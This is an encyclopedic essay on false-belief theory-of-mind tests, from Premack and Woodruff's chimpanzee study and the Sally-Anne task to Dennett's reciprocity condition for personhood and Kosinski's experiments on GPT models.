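# Do language models attribute beliefs to others? Theory-of-mind tests and Dennett's reciprocity condition

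## False-belief tests and how they are given to language models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Since the early 1980s psychologists have tested children for it with short stories about a person who is mistaken, and researchers now give the same stories to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In one story, Sally puts her marble in a basket, and someone moves it to a box while she is out. A model that completes the sentence "Sally will look for her marble in the" with "basket" is correct, but it may have attributed a belief to Sally or arrived at the word some other way. The difference also matters to philosophy, because Daniel Dennett argued in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976) that being a person requires the capacity for beliefs and desires about others' beliefs and desires.

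### From chimpanzees to children

The false-belief test grew out of an experiment on a chimpanzee. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, meaning that it attributes mental states to itself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them to others can help predict what those others will do.

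Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage trying to reach bananas that hung too high, lay too far outside the bars, or lay behind a box. In one version, the box held heavy cement blocks. A trainer froze the last five seconds of the tape, gave Sarah two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, and left the room while she chose. She chose correctly 21 times out of 24 and made all three errors on the problem with the cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah thought the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to reach them.

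Premack and Woodruff also considered rival explanations. Sarah might have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would do there, without considering what the actor knew. Or she might have recognised a familiar sequence with its end missing and picked the piece that completed it, which is close to what a language model does. They acknowledged that this first experiment could not distinguish between the explanations, and described other experiments that might.

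Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, and other commentators on the chimpanzee paper raised a deeper difficulty. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) gives the example of an animal that knows there is chocolate in a basket and sees a second animal searching for food. The first animal can expect the second to go to the basket simply because the chocolate is there. Because a true belief matches the world, an observer who tracks only the world makes the same predictions as one who tracks the believer's mind. Their predictions differ when the belief is false.

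Dennett had already made a similar argument in 1976, using deception as the example. If one animal gets another to act in a way that fits the other's beliefs about its surroundings but not the surroundings themselves, an explanation of that action has to include those beliefs. If the beliefs are true, the explanation can leave them out and lose nothing.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the argument into a test for children in 1983. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) retells their story. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer. When Maxi comes back, the child being tested has to say where he will look. According to Wimmer and Perner's abstract, reproduced on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the children aged three to four pointed to the right place in both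 of two such stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

The stories then continued, with the main character wanting either to tell a friend where the object was or to mislead a rival about it. A character who wrongly thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard will send the friend there and, trying to lie, will send the rival to the drawer, where the chocolate really is. Children who had answered the first question correctly worked this out 85% of the time, at every age. This is better evidence than a single correct answer, because the children had to use the character's false belief to solve a new problem.

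### The two standard stories

*Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) introduced the simplified version that became standard, designed for use with autistic children. In this unexpected transfer task, the experimenter uses two dolls to act out a story in which one doll places an object and leaves, and the other moves it while the first is away.

1. The child shows that they know which doll is Sally and which is Anne.
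2. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves.
3. Anne takes the marble and hides it in her box.
4. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble.
5. Two control questions follow: where the marble really is, and where it was in the beginning.

The control questions test whether a child followed the story, and every child in this study answered both correctly. Of the 27 typically developing children, whose average age was four years and five months, 23 passed the belief question on both trials, as did 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children failed both times, and all 16 pointed to where the marble really was. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that these children could not represent what Sally believed.

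The other standard story, which psychologists call the unexpected contents task, concerns a container with a misleading label. In the version Wellman and colleagues describe, a child sees a crayon box, says it contains crayons, then opens it and finds sweets. The experimenter asks what Mary, who has never looked in the box, will think is inside. The right answer is crayons, but younger children tend to say sweets. Mary's mistake comes from the label rather than from someone moving an object, so the child has to work out what a person would conclude from the outside of the box alone. Experimenters can also ask what the child thought was inside before opening it, and younger children often get this wrong too.

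In a true-belief version of the story, Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble to the box. The right answer is now "box", but a child who understands nothing about belief will also say "box", because that is where the marble is. This version can't show on its own whether the child understands belief, but it is a useful control. The two versions together are more informative than either alone, because different rules for answering predict different pairs of answers.

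| Rule for answering | Sally is out during the move | Sally watches the move |
|---|---|---|
| Name the place where the marble is now | Box (wrong) | Box (right) |
| Name the place where the marble was first | Basket (right) | Basket (wrong) |
| Name the place where Sally believes it is | Basket (right) | Box (right) |

The false-belief story by itself excludes only the first rule. Someone who always names the original location gets full marks on it.

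### When children pass, and what a pass is worth

Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies of false-belief tasks. Children aged two and a half answered more than 80% of the questions incorrectly. They reached 50% correct at about three years and eight months, and from four years on they did reliably better than chance. Nearly all the tasks offered two possible answers, so children answering at random would have scored about 50%. The youngest scored well below that because they consistently named the real location. The transfer and contents tasks were equally hard, and it made no difference whether the character was a doll, a drawing or a living person.

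The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that children worldwide make the same shift from consistently wrong to consistently right answers, typically in the preschool years. Some researchers think infants understand false belief, but most still place theory of mind in the preschool years. The encyclopedia calls false-belief understanding in apes doubtful, although apes in *Great apes use self experience to anticipate* (2019) looked in anticipation at the place where a mistaken actor would search.

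Some researchers doubt that a four-year-old who passes has understood Maxi's belief. Medical Xpress (2021) reported on a study that added a third box to the story. Four- and five-year-olds then guessed between the two empty boxes. The researchers suggest that these children follow a simpler rule, that people who cannot see something do not know about it and will therefore get it wrong. With two boxes, the only empty one is also the correct answer, so the rule happens to work. The 1985 results do not fit this explanation well. On the second trial, the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket, which left the basket and box both empty, yet 23 of the 27 typically developing children chose correctly on both trials. This was one small group, however, so the result does not settle the matter.

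Bloom and German argue that passing the test takes more than an understanding of false belief. A child has to follow two characters, remember two locations and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. A child can fail for any of these reasons and still know a good deal about minds. Two-year-olds, for example, are more likely to name a toy on a high shelf and gesture towards it if the parent they are asking for help did not see it put there. Bloom and German therefore think that failure shows little, but they do treat success as evidence, and write that a chimpanzee that passed "would be big news". Treating success as evidence is reasonable for chimpanzees and toddlers, who have not read the literature on false belief. It is much less safe for a system whose training text may include that literature.

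### How a language model takes the test

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a piece of a word. The text that someone gives the model is the prompt. For any prompt the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

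P(token) = exp(score of that token) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

To produce a longer text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the prompt and repeats the process.

This gives researchers two ways to run a false-belief test. They can let the model write an answer and mark it as they would a child's, or they can stop the story just before the crucial word and compare the probabilities of "basket" and "box". *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) uses the difference between the model's scores for the two words. A difference of 2 in favour of "basket" makes that word about seven times as probable as "box", since exp(2) is roughly 7.4. This measure detects shifts that a pass-or-fail mark would hide.

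Language models receive the test as text, without dolls or a puppet stage, so the wording has to supply every detail, including whether Sally left the room and whether the box is transparent. Unlike with a four-year-old, a researcher can give a model the same story hundreds of times with one detail changed, and no run affects the next unless the researcher puts the earlier text into the prompt.

The great weakness of these tests is that the model's training text may contain them. The Sally and Anne story was published in 1985, and there were already well over a hundred false-belief studies when Wellman and colleagues counted them. Sahin and colleagues note that such stories are common in training corpora, so a correct answer could come from a memorised story. It could also come from a learned template in which the owner puts an object somewhere and leaves, the object is moved, and the owner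 returns and looks in the first place. A similar objection applied to Sarah's performance, but it is stronger for language models. Premack and Woodruff had to suppose that a chimpanzee might have met something like the problem before, whereas it is reasonable to assume by default that the test itself appeared many times in a language model's training text.

Changing the names and objects in a story helps rule out that the model memorised it, but does little to rule out that the model learned a template. To test for that, researchers use altered tasks, which keep the story's familiar structure but make a small change to it that affects what the character should believe. The true-belief control is one example. In another, the character can clearly see what is inside the container. Researchers then check whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

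### The intentional stance and the counting of orders

Even if a model passed every such variation, we would still have to say what it means to attribute a belief about a belief to a machine. Dennett had introduced vocabulary for this before the chimpanzee experiment, in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He considers someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could work from the state of the circuits (the physical stance) or from knowledge of the program (the design stance), but neither is practical against a good machine. The player does better to assume that the computer has certain information and goals, and to work out the most rational move given them. This is the intentional stance, and anything whose behaviour we can predict and explain this way is an intentional system. The definition leaves open whether the computer really has beliefs. Dennett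 thought that calling them beliefs or "belief-analogues" makes no difference to the prediction.

Intentional systems differ in how many mental states one has to nest inside each other to describe them, and that number is the order of the ascription. The Sally story gives the first two steps, and a dog in Dennett's 1976 essay gives the third:

- **First order:** Sally believes that the marble is in the basket.
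- **Second order:** The child believes that Sally believes that the marble is in the basket.
- **Third order:** The dog intends that its owner believe that it wants to go out. (It scratches at the door, the owner gets up to open it, and the dog takes the owner's chair.)

Premack and Woodruff remark that human beings become uncomfortable after about four such steps.

Psychologists count one order fewer than Dennett. They usually call the Sally-Anne story a first-order task, because the child has to work out one belief, Sally's. Dennett also counts the child's own belief about Sally's, so a child who passes by attributing a belief to Sally is a second-order intentional system in his sense. *John thinks that Mary thinks that…*, a later paper on five- to ten-year-olds, calls beliefs like John's "second-order", but a child who attributes one to John is at the third order for Dennett.

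The simplest false-belief story, which most four-year-olds can manage, already reaches the second-order level that Dennett's condition of personhood mentions, but only if the one answering gets to "basket" by considering what Sally believes. If a first-order description predicts the same answers, for instance that the system has information about how such stories usually end, then the correct answer gives no reason to adopt a second-order description.

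## What Dennett's reciprocity condition requires

A run of correct answers does not by itself justify a second-order description. Dennett proposed a rule for when such a description is justified. He was asking what separates persons from the many other things, such as dogs and chess computers, whose behaviour we predict by attributing beliefs and desires to them.

### Where reciprocity stands among the six conditions

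Dennett lists six conditions for being a person. A person is rational, is something to which we ascribe mental states, and counts as a person partly because others take a certain attitude towards it. A person can also take that attitude in return (the reciprocity condition), can communicate in words, and is conscious in some special way.

Anything that meets one of Dennett's conditions of rationality, mental states and the attitude of others meets all three, because taking the intentional stance towards something means treating it as rational and ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Many things meet them. Dennett even includes a potted ivy that grows round a corner towards the light, though only as a very low-grade intentional system. Reciprocity requires these three conditions and something more. Verbal communication requires reciprocity, and the special sort of consciousness requires verbal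 communication. Dennett had once been tempted to put language before reciprocity, because he thought an animal without words could no more have beliefs about beliefs than beliefs about Friday. He changed his mind after asking people for examples of animals that seemed to have such beliefs about beliefs.

The conditions concern persons in the moral sense, meaning agents with rights and responsibilities whom others can hold to account. Reciprocity requires attributing a mind to the other party, but it does not require treating them well. Dennett cites Thomas Nagel's remark that extreme hostility towards someone is compatible with treating them as a person, and Dwight Van de Vate's observation that a murderer treats the victim as a person in a way that someone guilty of manslaughter may not.

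On Dennett's definition, an intentional system is second-order if the mental states we ascribe to it include some that are about mental states, as in "S believes that T desires that p" or "S hopes that T fears that q". S and T can be the same, as in "S believes that S desires that p". Dennett calls it a fundamental mistake to count every believer as second-order on the grounds that whoever believes something also believes that they believe it. We may often expect the further belief, but it never follows automatically. A dog, for example, can want its supper without having an opinion about what it wants.

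Beliefs about others matter more for reciprocity than beliefs about one's own mental states, which become important for self-consciousness, because Dennett introduces reciprocity as taking the intentional stance towards other things. A system with beliefs about its own desires and none about anyone else's would fit the definition of a second-order intentional system, but it could not work out where Sally will look.

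### The behaviourist test

Morgan's canon is a rule in psychology that one should ascribe to a creature no more mind than is needed to explain its behaviour. Dennett takes it to mean that anyone who has already adopted the intentional stance should ascribe the simplest and lowest-order beliefs and desires that account for what the creature does. Some others have read it as a ban on mental terms altogether.

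Suppose a dog, Fido, begs for his supper. We can explain this with a first-order description, in which Fido wants to eat and believes that his master will feed him if he begs. Adding that Fido believes his begging makes his master believe that Fido wants supper yields no new predictions. His begging is also consistent with his treating his master as a machine that dispenses supper when he begs. Dennett points out that he puts a dime in a candy machine without supposing that the coin gives the machine a belief about what he wants.

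In Dennett's terms, a creature that treats everyone as a stimulus-response machine is a behaviourist, like the psychologists who explained what animals do without reference to what they think. A first-order intentional system is in the same position, since it has beliefs and desires but ascribes none to anything else. It can still manage others very well by learning which stimulus brings which response, as long as their beliefs are true. Dennett concludes that we have good evidence of a second-order system only where a behaviourist in its place would have failed, and deception is the obvious place to look.

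The dog that gets her owner out of his chair by scratching at the door may only appear to be such a case. Dennett got the story from the owner, Peter Ashley, whose dog had first whimpered in front of him without success. Dennett points out that if scratching usually gets the door opened, the dog may believe only that scratching makes Ashley walk to the door, which leaves the chair free. A trick with no such history, such as running to the window, looking out and growling suspiciously, would have been better evidence, but Dennett thought it highly implausible that a dog would do this.

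The dog's history with the door, like a language model's training text, is a record of what has worked before. Such a record could produce the response without any thought about what the other party believes.

Novelty is hard to define, though, and a single clever performance proves little. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought Dennett had given researchers too little guidance. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, Bennett (1990) writes that someone who proposed a higher-order explanation and found no simpler alternative could only hope that no more ingenious colleague would find one. His own rule is to ask what all the situations in which the behaviour occurs have in common.

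Bennett's example is a monkey's warning call, a kind of case Dennett had used to illustrate his method in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983). The caller might want its companions to climb into the trees, or it might want them to believe that a leopard is near. Only the second is a thought about a thought. If the monkey calls only when climbing is the useful response, the first, simpler explanation is enough. But if the others could use the news in several ways, and the monkey calls whenever any of these would help, then the common factor is the information that a leopard is near. Bennett thinks we may then include that information in our account of what the caller wants the others to believe. He adds that without language we cannot get any closer than this to an animal's thoughts about the beliefs of others.

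Altered tasks apply much the same idea to language models. A rule about baskets and boxes may explain a model's correct answers if they all come from stories with the same baskets and boxes. But when the stories have little in common except what someone believes, any explanation of the correct answers has to include the belief.

### The bird with the broken wing

Some birds that nest near the ground pretend to have a broken wing when a predator approaches, which leads the predator away from the nest. The alternative explanation for the behavior of Ashley's dog does not work here, since the bird has hardly had the chance to condition the local foxes through repeated trials. It seems we have to say the bird intends the fox to believe, falsely, that the bird is easy prey.

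Dennett writes that "the bird is as much a second-order Intentional system as any man", though he accepts the facts that lead most people to call its behavior mere instinct. All birds of the species do it, even when they would do better to stay on the nest, and the pattern is rigid and presumably genetic. Nobody supposes that the bird reasons about what the fox will think. But people also act intelligently without running through their reasons, and any explanation of why birds evolved this behavior has to mention the usefulness of giving predators false beliefs. Dennett uses the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's phrase "an order which is there" for a pattern of reasons that fits what a creature does, whether or not the creature explicitly represents those reasons in its head.

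So for Dennett, a system can have a belief about a belief without any inner representation of it. Representationalism holds instead that a belief requires an inner state carrying its content. If Dennett is right, finding no representation of Sally's belief inside a language model would not show that the model attributes no belief to her.

The verdict on the bird is hard to reconcile with Morgan's canon. If one kind of stimulus reliably triggers one kind of movement, we can predict what the bird will do without attributing any thoughts to it, let alone thoughts about the fox's thoughts. Dennett arrives at his second-order description by shifting from what the bird will do next to why there are birds that do it. Bennett's rule doesn't allow this shift, because under it a behaviour with a single trigger doesn't justify attributing thoughts.

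Two decades later, in *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett returned to the example with more information and more caution. The ethologist Carolyn Ristau had found that piping plovers watch the direction of the predator's gaze and step up their display when it seems to lose interest. Some plovers also treat cows differently, squawking and pecking to drive them off, since cows don't eat birds. Although this behaviour is much more flexible than a rigid reflex, Dennett calls such animals "unthinking natural psychologists", because a long list of rules of the form "if you see this, do that" would produce the same behaviour without an internal model of the predator's mind. He calls the reason for the display a free-floating rationale because it explains why the behaviour exists even if no bird has ever represented it.

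Dennett does not withdraw his claim that the plover is a second-order system, but he writes that this begins to look less important than how its competence is organised. When he asks whether an animal thinks as we do, he looks for reasons that its nervous system itself represents. The ethologist Andrew Whiten had suggested that an animal needs an internal representation of another's desire once the list of rules becomes too long to manage. Dennett replies that nobody knows how long is too long, and that a brain might run a few hundred thousand such rules together without trouble. A large language model might also hold a very long list of rules, so even success on varied tests could come from following them.

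Keeping a secret is a harder case for the list. In Dennett's analysis, Bill keeps p secret from Jim only if Bill believes p, believes that Jim does not, wants Jim not to come to believe it, and believes that he can prevent it. In the 1970s the primatologist Emil Menzel showed individual chimpanzees where he had hidden food while the rest of the group was locked in a cage out of sight. The informed chimpanzees often deceived the others. Even so, Dennett groups chimpanzees with the birds and hares, and holds that free-floating rationales can explain the rudimentary higher-order states of all these animals.

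### Why genuine reciprocity takes a third order

In the same 1976 essay, Dennett says that genuine reciprocity requires third-order states, not just second-order ones. He bases his argument on the philosopher Paul Grice's analysis of meaning.

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, separates two uses of the word. Spots can mean measles, and in that sense nobody means anything by them. When a bus conductor rings the bell three times to signal that the bus is full, somebody does mean something. Grice explains the conductor's kind of meaning by the speaker's intentions. In the version that Dennett uses, a speaker U means something by an utterance if, for some audience A, U intends three things:

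1. that A respond in a particular way, for example by coming to believe something;
2. that A recognise that U intends this response;
3. that A respond in this way because of that recognition.

The second clause contains the third-order state: U *intends* that A *recognise* that U *intends* A to respond. (If the response is itself a belief, a fourth mental state follows at the end. Dennett counts the three that every case shares.)

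To show what is missing without it, Dennett borrows an example from Grice. A man's daughter has broken some china, and he leaves the pieces out for his wife to see. He intends her to believe something about their daughter, which is a second-order state. But his plan succeeds as soon as she sees the pieces, even if she never realises that he was involved. Dennett says that there has been no "encounter" between them, a term he takes from the sociologist Erving Goffman. If the man had told his wife about the china instead, she would have believed him because she recognised that he meant to inform her.

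Grice used the china case to make a slightly different point. To justify adding the second clause, he describes a man who leaves someone else's handkerchief at a murder scene to mislead the detective. The plan fails if the detective recognises the intention behind it. In the china case, Grice thinks the husband may well intend his wife to recognise his intention, but he still would not be telling her anything, because her belief would not depend on that recognition. Grice compares showing Mr X a photograph of another man behaving too familiarly with Mrs X and drawing Mr X a picture of the same scene. The photograph would persuade Mr X even if he found it by accident, but the drawing would persuade him only if he took it as an attempt to inform him. Someone can therefore have a third-order intention without communicating anything. Dennett agrees on this point and treats such intentions as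 necessary but not sufficient for communication.

People had been talking to each other long before Grice described intentions like these, but hardly anyone had consciously framed them. Dennett concludes that the intentions are real but mostly unconscious, another "order which is there". He also applies the analysis to the computers of the 1970s. A programmer who writes in Fortran, an early programming language, does not rely on the machine to recognise what the programmer intends, so the two do not communicate in Grice's sense. Howard Friedman pointed out to him that some Fortran compilers, the programs that translate the code for the machine, already corrected missing brackets and so seemed to diagnose what the operator meant. Dennett answered that they diagnosed only intentions about syntax, but he did not claim that no computer could ever do more. A chatbot comes closer to the case he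 left open, since its users constantly rely on it to work out what they want.

How much false-belief tests can show about reciprocity depends on which order it requires. A model that answers the Sally-Anne question by attributing a belief to Sally has reached the second order. But Sally is a character in a story and has no attitudes towards the model, so the task doesn't require mutual recognition. If genuine reciprocity takes a third order, passing the standard tests could at best show that a model has part of it. In *Kinds of Minds*, however, Dennett describes the step from first to second order, which the standard stories test, as the big one, and thinks that the higher orders depend only on how many layers an agent can hold in mind at once.

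### Necessary and not sufficient

Dennett treats reciprocity as necessary but not sufficient for being a person. He also requires verbal communication and self-consciousness, and he ties both to responsibility. Following Anscombe, he argues that we can hold someone responsible for an action only if they were aware of what they were doing, because only then can they give their reasons and let others argue them out of it.

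Dennett takes the last step from Harry Frankfurt, who held that persons have desires about which of their own desires should move them to act. Dennett thinks that acting on such a desire means treating oneself as one would treat another person, with arguments, threats and bribes. This is the only step at which he thinks the reasoning has to be conscious. Even meeting all six conditions would not guarantee that a being is a person, because he regards them as ideals that human beings only approximate and thinks any cutoff would be arbitrary. A language model that attributed beliefs to people as well as any human does would not be a person on that ground alone.

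### Objections to the condition

Some critics think the conditions exclude too many human beings. Wilson (1984), in *Functionalism and Moral Personhood*, points to infants, the mentally ill and the comatose, to whom we have obligations even though we can often predict their behaviour without ascribing higher-order states. He argues that Morgan's canon makes this worse, since a person loses a qualification for personhood every time we explain their behaviour with fewer levels of intentionality.

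In *On Dennett's Conditions of Personhood*, Young invents a killer called Grundy, who takes human beings for hostile automata and has no beliefs about anyone's mind. Young expects us to still hold Grundy accountable. That is less clear than he suggests, because a defendant who sincerely took his victims for machines could fairly claim to be insane, and nobody could reason with him about what he had done to them. The cases of infants and the comatose are a stronger objection to using the conditions to decide who deserves protection than to Dennett's account of who can bear responsibility. Dennett says openly that we deny infants at least some important elements of personhood.

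For machines, the more pressing worry is the opposite one, that the condition is too easy to meet. If a second-order description is correct whenever it is useful for prediction, almost anything might qualify. Young imagines a faulty television that happens to be repaired by the sound vibrations of an angry voice. Its owner can predict this by saying that the set wanted to upset him, noticed that he was angry and was sorry. Young describes gravitation in the same way, as bodies that love each other and adjust their attraction in order to please. Wilson adds that a chess player may find it natural to think that the computer intends him to believe that it is planning a certain attack, which is a third-order state.

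Dennett could appeal to Morgan's canon and say that we need no such descriptions of televisions. Young's answer is that human behaviour also has a purely physical explanation in principle, so a canon strict enough to disqualify the television would disqualify us too. Wilson makes the related objection that a person's status would then depend on how clever the explainer was.

Dennett (1981) gives a better reply in *True Believers*. For him, a real believer is a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously". In his example, attributing beliefs to a lectern gives us no predictive power that we lacked. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will not move, but we already knew that and chose the beliefs to fit. The same goes for Young's television and his loving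 planets, where the mental vocabulary only rewords a regularity that someone had found by other means.

Dennett also denies that this depends on the observer. Anyone can choose whether to take the stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body. If they never thought of the broker as wanting to buy shares, they would miss that countless different finger movements and sounds would all order the same 500 shares of General Motors and have much the same effect on the market. This pattern exists even if an observer can make predictions without it. A complete physical explanation of human beings would therefore not abolish persons, which makes Young's dilemma much weaker.

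This reply defends beliefs in general, but second-order beliefs need their own defence. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, states the requirement more exactly. Under his unity condition, mental terms are legitimate only where they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat fails this condition because one simple mechanical description covers everything it does. We can extend the condition to second-order descriptions, which are then legitimate only where they unify behaviour that first-order descriptions leave unconnected. This version excludes the television and fits the behaviourist test well. Dennett would have to give up his original verdict on the feigning bird, at least if the display is as rigid as he supposed in 1976. That seems acceptable, since a condition that a reflex can meet would tell us very little about a language model.

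### Ward's version for AI

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, turns Dennett's list into three conditions for AI personhood: agency, theory of mind and self-awareness. An AI system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals. Ward treats this as equivalent to adapting robustly in a range of environments to achieve coherent goals. The system has theory of mind to the extent that it has higher-order states, such as beliefs about others' beliefs. An AI person should also be able to use these states to interact and communicate in language, a requirement for which Ward adopts Grice's third-order intention. Self-awareness includes the ability to reflect on one's own goals and change them. Ward considers the three conditions necessary but says they may not be sufficient, since having a body and a continuing identity could also matter.

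Language models fit this scheme awkwardly because they produce fluent language whether or not they attribute anything to anyone. In Dennett's order of dependence, real verbal communication would guarantee reciprocity, but fluent text alone doesn't, because it isn't enough for communication in Grice's sense. Ward recognizes this problem and doubts that the way models use language shows theory of mind.

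Ward therefore turns to psychological tests, including false-belief stories and tests of irony, indirect requests and faux pas. The best models sometimes did better than people, but their performance depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and on details of training. Models with further training to follow instructions did better, and one research group suggested that such training rewards attention to the other speaker. Ward knew of no tests for the kind of self-reflection Frankfurt had in mind. Ward concluded that the evidence is inconclusive on whether any current system is a person. The theory-of-mind tests behind that conclusion date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

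Ward relies on the intentional stance to settle whether a system has mental states at all, so the worry that mental states are too easy to attribute carries over. Requiring robust behaviour across environments partly protects the agency condition, but the theory-of-mind condition has no safeguard of its own. A high score on a test could satisfy it even if a first-order description predicted the same score. Dennett's behaviourist test would provide a safeguard, and the sensitivity to wording that Ward reports is the kind of evidence it requires. A system that works out what Sally believes should change its answer when her belief changes, but not when only the wording does.

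## The case that models track beliefs: Kosinski's experiments

Michal Kosinski, a computational psychologist at Stanford, produced the best-known evidence that some language models adjust their answers when a character's belief changes. Gilson (2023) reports in *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans* that Kosinski first gave twenty versions of the unexpected contents task to OpenAI's early GPT models and put the project on hold when the models did poorly. In January 2023 he tried the latest releases, and they got the tasks right.

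In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), Kosinski reported that davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 from November 2022, solved 93% of his false-belief tasks, matching nine-year-old children. He posted seven versions of the paper between February 2023 and November 2024, adding true-belief controls and choosing a plainer title. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published it as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). With the controls, which made the test stricter, davinci-003 solved only 20% of the tasks, but the newer GPT-4 solved 75%.

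### A by-product of learning to predict text

Kosinski hypothesizes that language models may develop theory of mind through training, without anyone deliberately building it in. Human writing is full of people who want things, suspect things and misunderstand each other, so a model that can keep track of mental states will predict the next word better than one that can't. His example is the sentence "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy", which a model can handle well only if it separates what each woman thinks from how Akasha really feels.

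As precedents for abilities that arise this way, Kosinski mentions image-processing networks that learned to count and that respond to optical illusions much as people do, and language models that picked up translation and arithmetic while learning to predict words. He also points to evidence from human development. Children with better language skills do better on theory-of-mind tests, people with minimal exposure to language acquire theory of mind late, and people who read fiction or take part in family discussions tend to score higher.

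Most of this human evidence is correlational, and a child who understands other minds may talk about them more. It also comes from people who see faces and play with siblings as well as hear language. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes a way to estimate how much language alone contributes. Researchers measure how predictable each answer to a false-belief story is for a language model, then check whether predictability accounts for the answers people give. If it does, exposure to language could in principle be enough. If the character's knowledge still affects people's answers after controlling for predictability, people must be relying on something more. Trott and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-3 in 2022, but Kosinski lists their work among the studies in which early models struggled, so their result doesn't establish how much a better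 model could learn from text alone.

### Sam and the bag of popcorn

Kosinski had research assistants who didn't know his hypothesis write new stories, because the models might have memorised existing ones. They wrote 20 unexpected contents tasks and 20 unexpected transfer tasks. In one contents task, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn and labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, and she reads the label. The story mentions popcorn and chocolate equally often, so a model can't find the answer by counting words.

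In the 2023 versions, Kosinski followed the story with one of three unfinished sentences and recorded the probability davinci-003 gave each word. He reset the model each time.

| Unfinished sentence | "popcorn" | "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| She can clearly see that it is full of … | 100% | 0% |
| She believes that the bag is full of … | 0% | 99% |
| She is delighted that she has found this bag. She loves eating … | 14% | 82% |

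The first sentence, which begins with Sam opening the bag, tests whether the model has tracked what is inside. The second tests directly whether it tracks her belief, but the word "believes" might hint that she is wrong, since stories rarely mention that someone believes the obvious. Kosinski added the third sentence to remove that hint. The model still completed it with "chocolate", then wrote that Sam would be surprised when she opened the bag.

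He also fed davinci-003 the story one sentence at a time and tracked the third probability. After the opening sentence, "popcorn" was the more likely word. The two words became equally likely, at about 50% each, as the story introduced the label and the fact that Sam had never seen the bag before. After the sentence explaining that she could not see inside, "chocolate" rose to about 80%. Kosinski then had Sam open the bag and look, and "chocolate" fell to about zero.

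In the transfer story Kosinski examined, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. The model gave a 98% probability that John would look in the basket. It could have reached this answer with a rule that people look where they last put things, so Kosinski added a stage in which Mark moved the cat while John watched. The probability of "basket" then fell from 80% to 10%. It rose again when John put the cat back, and stayed high when Mark moved it while John was away.

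Finally, Kosinski shuffled the words of each of the two stories 10,000 times. Davinci-003 gave the right combination of three answers to 3% of the shuffled popcorn stories and 11% of the shuffled cat stories. Picking between the two words at random would give 12.5%. Word order therefore mattered, which rules out word counts as an explanation. But shuffling also destroys any familiar plot, so the model could still have been following a template.

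Some critics accepted the results but rejected their description as theory of mind. HOLO's *Do Large Language Models Display Emergent Theory of Mind?* quotes the complexity researcher Melanie Mitchell, who called that label a "vast over-interpretation" and thought the results fitted earlier findings that language models can keep track of variables in simple stories. But to get the cat story right by tracking variables, a model needs one for where the cat is and another that changes only when John sees or does something. It is not obvious what the second variable would represent if not John's belief. The objection is stronger against the breadth of Kosinski's claim than against the claim that davinci-003 followed John's belief in this story.

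### Sixteen correct answers for one point

Success on two stories might still reflect a lucky choice of stories. The published study uses 40 tasks, each with a false-belief story and three true-belief controls that differ from it only slightly. In the popcorn story, for instance, Sam's belief becomes true if the label is correct, if someone tells her what is in the bag, or if she looks inside. Each of these four stories also has a version with popcorn and chocolate swapped. The model gets two prompts for each of the eight stories, one about the facts and one about the character's belief, and earns the point for the task only if all 16 answers are right.

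Guessing between two words would almost never succeed:

(1/2)^16 = 1/65,536

A model that answered every factual question correctly but chose randomly on the belief questions would have a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight belief questions in a task right. Over 40 tasks, it would solve about 0.16 tasks on average.

Simple rules do no better. A model that assumes the character is always wrong correctly answers "chocolate" when Sam has seen only the misleading label, but it gives the same answer when she has looked inside and seen the popcorn. It would get 10 of the 16 prompts right and receive no credit. A model that repeats the label passes a control with a corrected label but fails when Sam looks in the bag. One that names the real contents fails the false-belief story. To pass everything, a rule has to take into account what Sam has read, seen and heard, which makes it close to a small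 theory of how people form beliefs.

This scoring is so strict that the results are easy to misread. If errors were spread evenly across the prompts, a model would need to answer about 98% of them correctly to solve 75% of the tasks, and about 90% to solve 20%. An even spread is unlikely, because half the prompts are only about facts, but a model that solves 20% of the tasks could still be answering most prompts correctly.

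### How the scores changed as the test improved

Kosinski gave the full set of tasks to eleven models. GPT-1, GPT-2 and the smaller versions of GPT-3 solved none. Davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, from March 2023, each solved 20%. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 solved 75%, including 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

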